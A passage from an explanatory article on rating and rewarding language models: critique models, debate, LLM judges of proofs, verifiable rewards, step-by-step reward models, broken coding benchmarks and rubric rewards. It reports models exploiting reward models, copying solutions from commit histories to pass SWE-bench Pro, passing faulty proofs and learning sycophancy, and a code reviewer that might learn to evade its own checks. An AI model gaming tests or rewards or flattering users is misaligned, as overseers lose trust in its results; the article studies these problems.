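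A company could measure over-reliance directly. It could add an invented fault to the critiques of some correct answers, remove any mention of the real fault from the critiques of some wrong ones, and count how often raters accepted each kind of altered critique. It could also ask raters for a verdict before and after they see a critique, and count how often they change a right verdict to a wrong one.

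### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers and try to expose faults in each other's case, and the rater decides which is right. If a critique model makes a convincing mistake, the rater has to notice it herself, but in a debate the opposing model can strengthen its case by pointing it out.

With the Swedish question, one model would argue for 1963, perhaps citing the vote in parliament that year. The other could agree about the vote but reply that drivers didn't change sides until 1967. The rater then knows what to look up. As long as the argument comes down to a point she can settle, she doesn't have to know the history or read everything the models wrote.

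Some evidence for this comes from QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. McAleese and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, in which judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Wen and colleagues' raters, by contrast, became less accurate when the model argued more persuasively, but they heard only one side, so no opposing debater could challenge a quotation the model might have invented.

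These results may not carry over to other kinds of rating. McAleese and colleagues point out that research on debate has mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. A debater can often settle a dispute there by quoting the story. A rater judging a proof already has the whole text but can't tell whether a step is valid. A debate between two models about that step might run for pages without giving her anything she can check. Debate also does little to expose an error that both models share, and it gives her more to read.

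### How accurately AI judges grade proofs

If raters need this much help, a company may prefer to have a language model, called an LLM judge, do the rating. In Nahum and colleagues' study, language models checked facts against a source more accurately than the crowdworkers did. Mathematical proofs are a harder test for LLM judges because the human graders are experts.

Dekoninck and colleagues had language models grade 292 of the proofs that their olympiad judges had labelled correct or incorrect. The table shows how often some of these models agreed with the human labels, based on either a single verdict or the majority of five verdicts from the same model.

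| LLM judge | Single verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Small model trained on the human labels | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| The same small model before this training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Two olympiad judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they had both graded, so GPT-5 matched a human judge about as often as another human judge did. With 292 proofs, the margin of error is more than three points either way, too wide to tell whether GPT-5 or a second human judge does better. Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a judge that called every proof incorrect would have scored about 64%, more than GPT-4.1 did.

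Some of GPT-5's disagreements with the labels must be mistakes by the humans. If the labels are wrong 5% of the time and GPT-5 makes its mistakes independently of the human judges, then its error rate m satisfies

0.893 = 0.95 × (1 - m) + 0.05 × m

which gives an m of about 6%. But if GPT-5 misses the same well-hidden flaws as the human judges, its verdicts match their wrong labels and its true error rate is higher.

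Taking the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts hardly helped. If GPT-5's errors were random, the majority would differ from the label only about 1% of the time, but it differed 9.2% of the time. Wrong labels could account for about half of that. The rest suggests that GPT-5 tends to repeat its mistakes when it grades the same proof again, so a company can't remove such errors by collecting more verdicts from the same model.

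Cost is a strong argument for LLM judges. Grading all the proofs with GPT-5 cost about $118, or 40 cents per proof, while Gonzalez and colleagues' evaluators needed about 45 minutes for each university-level proof.

### Why the results depend on the task

LLM judges do best when they only have to compare an answer with a known one. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark final answers to olympiad problems using an answer key. This takes some judgement, because a correct answer may describe a set of numbers in words where the key uses symbols. The model accepted one of the 275 answers that human graders had marked wrong and rejected eight of the 525 they had marked right.

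Luong and colleagues also built a grader for whole proofs and gave it a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its scores correlated well with experts' scores, but the researchers didn't consider it a full substitute for experts and relied on human grading for their main results. A reference solution helps less with proofs than with final answers, because a valid proof may not resemble the reference. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested LLM judges, GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without the official solution and 89.0% with it, and the other models' accuracy also changed little.

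The kind of verdict a judge is asked for also matters. An earlier study found that language models judged proofs poorly. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute this partly to the study's older models and small number of problems, and partly to the fact that it asked models for a score on a scale, which is harder than deciding whether a proof is correct.

Comparing proofs may be easier still. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each hard problem in a set and then choose the best. A proof picked without judging was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini judged each proof separately, its choice was correct 36% of the time. When it compared proofs in pairs, as a preference rater does, its choice was correct up to 47% of the time. A flaw may stand out more when another proof handles the same step differently. Humans checked the chosen proofs, so this is good evidence that LLM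 judges can add useful information.

### Biases that AI judges share with people

LLM judges don't get tired, but using them in place of human raters doesn't remove biases such as a preference for certain styles. GPT-4, like human raters, favours lists and emojis. The reward models that Fein and colleagues audited, which are also automatic judges, gave hedged answers lower scores and often favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users.

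LLM judges may also have to judge their own work, a problem human raters don't have. When Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's proofs, three were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. The other three models all judged o3's proofs more accurately than o3 did, so its proofs weren't simply harder to judge. Each figure probably comes from only a few dozen proofs, but a model that overlooked an error while writing a proof could easily overlook it again when checking.

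Developers can reduce this problem by having a different model do the judging. Keeping an LLM judge from inheriting human errors is harder. The small model in the table improved by 13 points after Dekoninck and colleagues trained it to match the olympiad judges' verdicts. If those judges had consistently passed one kind of flawed proof, the model would have learned to pass such proofs too. Olympiad judges make few errors, so the risk here is modest, but it is much greater for an LLM judge that learns from hurried raters.

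### Combining people and models

People and models help each other most when they make different mistakes. Suppose an expert labels every proof, an LLM judge grades it separately, and a second expert rechecks only the proofs on which they disagree. If mistakes are independent and occur at the rates estimated above (5% for the expert and 6% for GPT-5), the second expert would recheck about 11% of the proofs, including about 94% of those the first expert mislabelled. Errors that both the first expert and the model missed would stay hidden, so the real benefit would be smaller.

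McAleese and colleagues tried something similar on ChatGPT's own training data. They had CriticGPT criticise answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who had reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

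The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques made raters four times better at finding errors. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total. Some contractors may also have believed complaints that were wrong. The result does suggest that a company with limited time for second reviews should use it on answers that a critique model has flagged.

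In 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described CriticGPT as built for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. Its successor, a code reviewer based on GPT-5, can read a whole codebase and run programs. In human evaluations, a version of GPT-5 with this access found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. OpenAI uses the reviewer on every code change its staff propose, and as of October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

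The reviewer's comments lead to a code change 53% of the time when a person wrote the code and 46% of the time when OpenAI's coding model wrote all of it. These rates are only a rough guide to accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The reviewer and the coding model use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They haven't seen its reviews become less effective, but they have no direct way to measure this.

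OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the automated checks it uses to train coding models. The training checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise some false alarms, and they may use information about the task that a reviewer wouldn't have. The reviewer that people see makes fewer comments so that people keep reading them. Trębacz and colleagues still consider over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may take a review without comments as proof that its code is safe.

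## Rewards based on checks rather than impressions

A critique model or an LLM judge adds another opinion of an answer, and style can sway that opinion too. For some tasks, developers can instead use a verifiable reward, set by an automatic check. Tone can't change the result, but someone still has to write the check, and it covers only part of what makes an answer good.

### Answers, tests and proofs

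The simplest check needs a question with a known answer. The developer tells the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box at the end, and a short program compares it with the known answer. On the question about Sweden, answer A would get a reward of 1 for 1967 and answer B would get 0 for 1963. A's suggestion to check the date and B's account of the traffic crossing the road wouldn't affect the rewards, because the program checks only the year.

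For code, the check runs the model's program on a set of test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For mathematics, the model can write its proof in Lean, a language in which every statement has an exact meaning. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the assumptions and earlier steps, so good phrasing can't make up for an invalid step. Unlike an answer key or a set of tests, which check only the result, a formal proof check covers the reasoning itself.

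The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' report on the Tülu 3 models. The developers kept the usual RLHF objective, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but replaced the reward model's score with 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were maths problems with known answers, and the other half were instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. This training raised the smallest model's score on grade-school maths from 84.3% to 87.6%, but barely changed its average over all tests. Adding a reward model's scores to the verified ones made the results noisier.

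*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied on such rewards much more heavily. An early version, R1-Zero, learned from them alone, with no example answers to imitate and no preference data. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the weight of each answer in training was

(reward - group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets -0.58. All 12 wrong answers get the same weight, whether they sound confident or hesitant, so the model gains nothing by making a wrong answer more convincing. This example leaves out a small set of rewards that DeepSeek also gave for correct formatting. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%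 during training.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that language models exploit them in long training runs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes other researchers moving to rule-based rewards for the same reason. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) is about a more efficient way to update models in this kind of training, where the reward usually depends only on the final answer.

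DeepSeek still needed preferences for other things. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For general requests, the final model learned from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek's own language model, not a human rater, had picked the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

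On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the final model won 87.6% of comparisons and R1-Zero won 24.7%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they scored 30.1% and 30.3%. The final model's greater appeal didn't come from getting more facts right, though it may deserve much of that appeal, since people need answers they can read.

### Why a check may not teach a model to admit doubt

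A verifiable reward doesn't penalise hedging, but it doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't solve a problem either. Declining to answer earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, some developers give wrong answers -1 instead. If declining still earned 0, a guess with probability p of being right would earn on average

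p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1

and guessing would pay only when p was above one half.

Dekoninck and colleagues looked at more than 1,700 incorrect solutions to competition problems and found only 114 in which the model said it couldn't solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, and even o3 was more likely to write an incorrect proof than to say it couldn't find one. They didn't test why, but training on final answers and raters' dislike of hedging are both plausible reasons.

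### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Canceling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, although the method is nonsense. A check on the final answer rewards this as much as a proper calculation.

Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often something similar happens on 112 competition problems with known answers. They asked several models for full solutions, kept those with the correct final answer and had their olympiad judges check the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about equally well on final answers alone. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

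Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. If the 30% is in percentage points, as the other figures suggest, o3 gave the right final answer nearly 90% of the time, and about a third of those right answers came with a faulty proof. A faulty proof can reach the right answer without a lucky guess, for example when it overlooks a case that doesn't affect the result. That may not matter to someone who only wants the number, but it would mislead a student trying to learn the method.

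Formal proofs would close this gap, but models have been worse at writing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of the problems that Dekoninck and colleagues took from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The best specialised formal model they cite, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of the full benchmark. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate system, reached 50%. These results are from 2025 and newer provers have come out since, so the difference has probably changed.

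### Judging one step at a time

Most reasoning isn't in a formal language, so checking it usually takes human judgement. Researchers can make that judgement easier by asking raters about one step at a time, so that they can't skip the difficult steps.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared this approach with checking final answers, using grade-school maths problems. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. Two people then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions by each model, all with the correct final answer. In each row of the table, a reward model also picked the best of 96 attempts at each problem.

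| Training | Wrong final answer | Reasoning error, average of two raters | Error found by both | Error found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward only | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then final-answer reward | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Human-written solutions, then step-by-step reward | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

The model that learned only from final answers made far more reasoning errors than the one with step-by-step rewards, although their final-answer accuracy differed little. But in the middle row, models reached the same low rate of reasoning errors without step-by-step rewards by first imitating human-written solutions and then using the reward model to choose among attempts. When a majority vote replaced the reward model, reasoning errors in that row rose to 12.1%.

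The last two columns give reason for caution about the raters, who seldom agreed that a solution was faulty even though the problems were short and the question was narrow. In the first row, at least one rater found an error in about 46 of the 200 solutions, but both found one in only about four. If we count only solutions in which both found an error, the first row has about four and the last row about one.

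In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test at OpenAI with harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To make the labels more useful, the researchers favoured solutions with wrong final answers that their current reward model scored highly. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. One doubtful step could therefore give an otherwise convincing solution a low score. For example, a solution with five steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 scores 0.29, while a solution with six steps at 0.95 scores 0.74.

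When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, the chosen one had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions, with their large reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels worked best, followed by the large model's verdicts on whole solutions and then final-answer checks. The researchers attribute the gap between the last two to final-answer checks approving solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

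Both experiments support step-by-step labels, but they measured different things. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and they graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. Their results show that judging steps helps to find right answers, but they didn't test whether training on such judgements produces sound reasoning. The evidence for that is still Uesato and colleagues' small and noisy comparison.

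Labelling every step is also expensive, so later researchers have tried to do without human labellers. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), a method called Math-Shepherd estimates the quality of a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. This brings back part of the original problem, because a bad step can score well if the model recovers from it. *LeanPRM* instead uses labels from Lean to train a model that checks proofs in ordinary language.

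But a learned step checker is still a reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that it can be gamed and is hard to inspect, the problems verifiable rewards were meant to solve. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that such checkers typically do poorly on problems harder than those in the usual training sets. DeepSeek avoided step checkers and other learned rewards.

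The format of a solution can matter as much as who checks it. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, had a language model rewrite solutions so that each step stated everything that had changed and justified it by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. LLM judges then checked each step separately. On 95 proofs with planted errors, these judges caught 94.7%, while judges who read the whole proof at once caught 83.2%. The difference was largest for hidden assumptions (90.6% against 62.5%), and there was none for arithmetic errors. Assumptions missed in smooth prose are easier to notice when the format requires a reason for each one. Two independent researchers built and tested this system themselves, and they didn't try the format on human raters.

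### When the check is wrong

An automatic check is only as reliable as its answer key or tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on changes to real software projects. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. After auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the company estimated that about 30% were broken.

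An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

Some tests were too strict and rejected working programs because of details the task hadn't specified. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete programs. The engineers named this low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Some tasks also had missing requirements or misleading instructions.

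Developers also use tests like those in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark as training rewards. A test that rejects good programs mostly wastes training effort, although it can also teach a model arbitrary habits. A test that passes bad programs rewards the model despite faults the test doesn't check for. Wen and colleagues' reward for passing the two easiest tests was an extreme case of this.

The scores on SWE-bench Pro also suggest that models were passing broken tasks. In eight months, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten percentage points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of the programs that passed broken tasks may have been good and others incomplete, but we can't tell which from the pass rate.

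Models can also pass a test without solving the problem themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. A copied solution can pass every test, so better tests wouldn't have exposed the copying. Evaluators had to check how the models got their answers or remove the histories.

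Even a check that works as intended can cause harm if training optimises too strongly for it. *Tulu 3* describes this over-optimisation with verifiable rewards. As its models moved further from their starting point, their average score across all tests usually fell. A word-counting program can check that a response has fewer than 200 words, but not whether the response answers the question.

### Rubrics for work without a single answer

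No answer key exists for a condolence letter or advice about a job offer. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and score each criterion separately. Scoring still requires judgement, but the rubric shows what the reward is based on, which a single preference vote doesn't.

Gaebler and colleagues built a 329-item rubric from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into criteria, and the researchers revised them over several rounds to remove gaps, overlaps and unclear scoring rules. The criteria include whether an answer overstates its certainty and whether it gives feedback that is too harsh. The researchers used 89 of the items in their experiments.

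A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + w₈₉s₈₉

Each s is a score and each w its weight. Developers can set the weights by hand or fit them to people's preferences. Gaebler and colleagues fitted them to rankings by an AI model guided by the constitution. In each experiment, the model to be trained also scored the items and ranked the answers, so its biases could affect both the scores and the rankings.

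The fitted weights for Gemma 3 12B, one of three models in the study, included one such bias, a positive weight on sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. This preference would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could find it and replace it with a penalty. They then had the trained models rate the same text for a user who claimed to like it and for one who claimed to dislike it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models, including on arguments, a kind of text left out of the training. Some difference remained, partly because the grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

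Developers can also prevent such weights. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a second version in which desirable behaviours couldn't get a negative weight and undesirable ones couldn't get a positive weight. As an invented example, suppose the user believes that Sweden switched in 1963, and the fitted weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.4 for completeness and 0.3 for agreeing with a user's mistake.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Agrees with mistake | Reward as fitted | Reward with sign constraint |
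|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (1967) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Answer B (1963) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The constraint lowers the third weight to zero, and A wins, though a real refit would change the other weights too. The constraint controls only the direction of a preference, not its strength. If raters had missed so many errors that accuracy got a weight of only 0.2, B would still win, 0.40 to 0.28. A's win also depends on the grader knowing that 1963 is wrong.

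A rubric can limit how much a model learns from biased labels, even without this constraint. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, and altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little, whether or not the signs were constrained. The rubric had an item on whether men and women were treated differently but none on which of them a recommendation favoured, so the reward could barely represent the stereotype.

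That protection has a drawback, because a rubric also can't directly reward good qualities it omits. A model may also learn to raise its score through behaviour the rubric doesn't cover. Gaebler and colleagues' experiment was only a weak test of such exploitation, because they trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set, which leaves less room for exploiting the rubric than reinforcement learning does.

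The wording of a rubric can introduce a bias of its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

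For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They tested both on messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. On average, the copies trained to emphasise a value gave unwarranted agreement 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on its opposite, a difference of 2.95 points. The gap was 0.34 points after ten training steps and was still growing when training stopped at 1,000. For supportiveness, the gap reached 5.98 points.

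Emphasising the values raised the rate only about two points above the 37.89% produced with a neutral judge. The researchers had also searched 3,602 values for ones likely to cause this problem. When they picked 20 at random instead, some rubrics increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do.

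### What people still have to judge

Someone has to decide what the reward should measure. Gaebler and colleagues could make a model more helpful by raising a single weight, but the model also became more helpful with harmful requests. No check can determine how high to set the weight, because that depends on how much harm people will accept in exchange for more help. A rubric makes this choice visible and easier to revise. Gaebler and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't settle whose values should prevail.

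Taste is hard to reduce to criteria. A rubric for a short story might require vivid detail and a consistent voice, but a dull story could have both. DeepSeek says it couldn't build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing. For these, it had people write or annotate example answers and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Open-ended advice is also hard to grade with a rubric. The rubric can cover whether an adviser considered the user's savings before telling her to quit her job, but whether she should quit depends on what she wants and on facts that nobody knows yet.

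Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that a proof checker can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem, for instance if the translation turns "at most" into "at least". A translation can also include contradictory assumptions, such as a number being both even and odd. Any conclusion then follows, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. To catch these errors, a person has to compare the formal statement with the original claim. That usually means reading a few lines instead of a whole proof, but the person has to know both the mathematics and the formal language.
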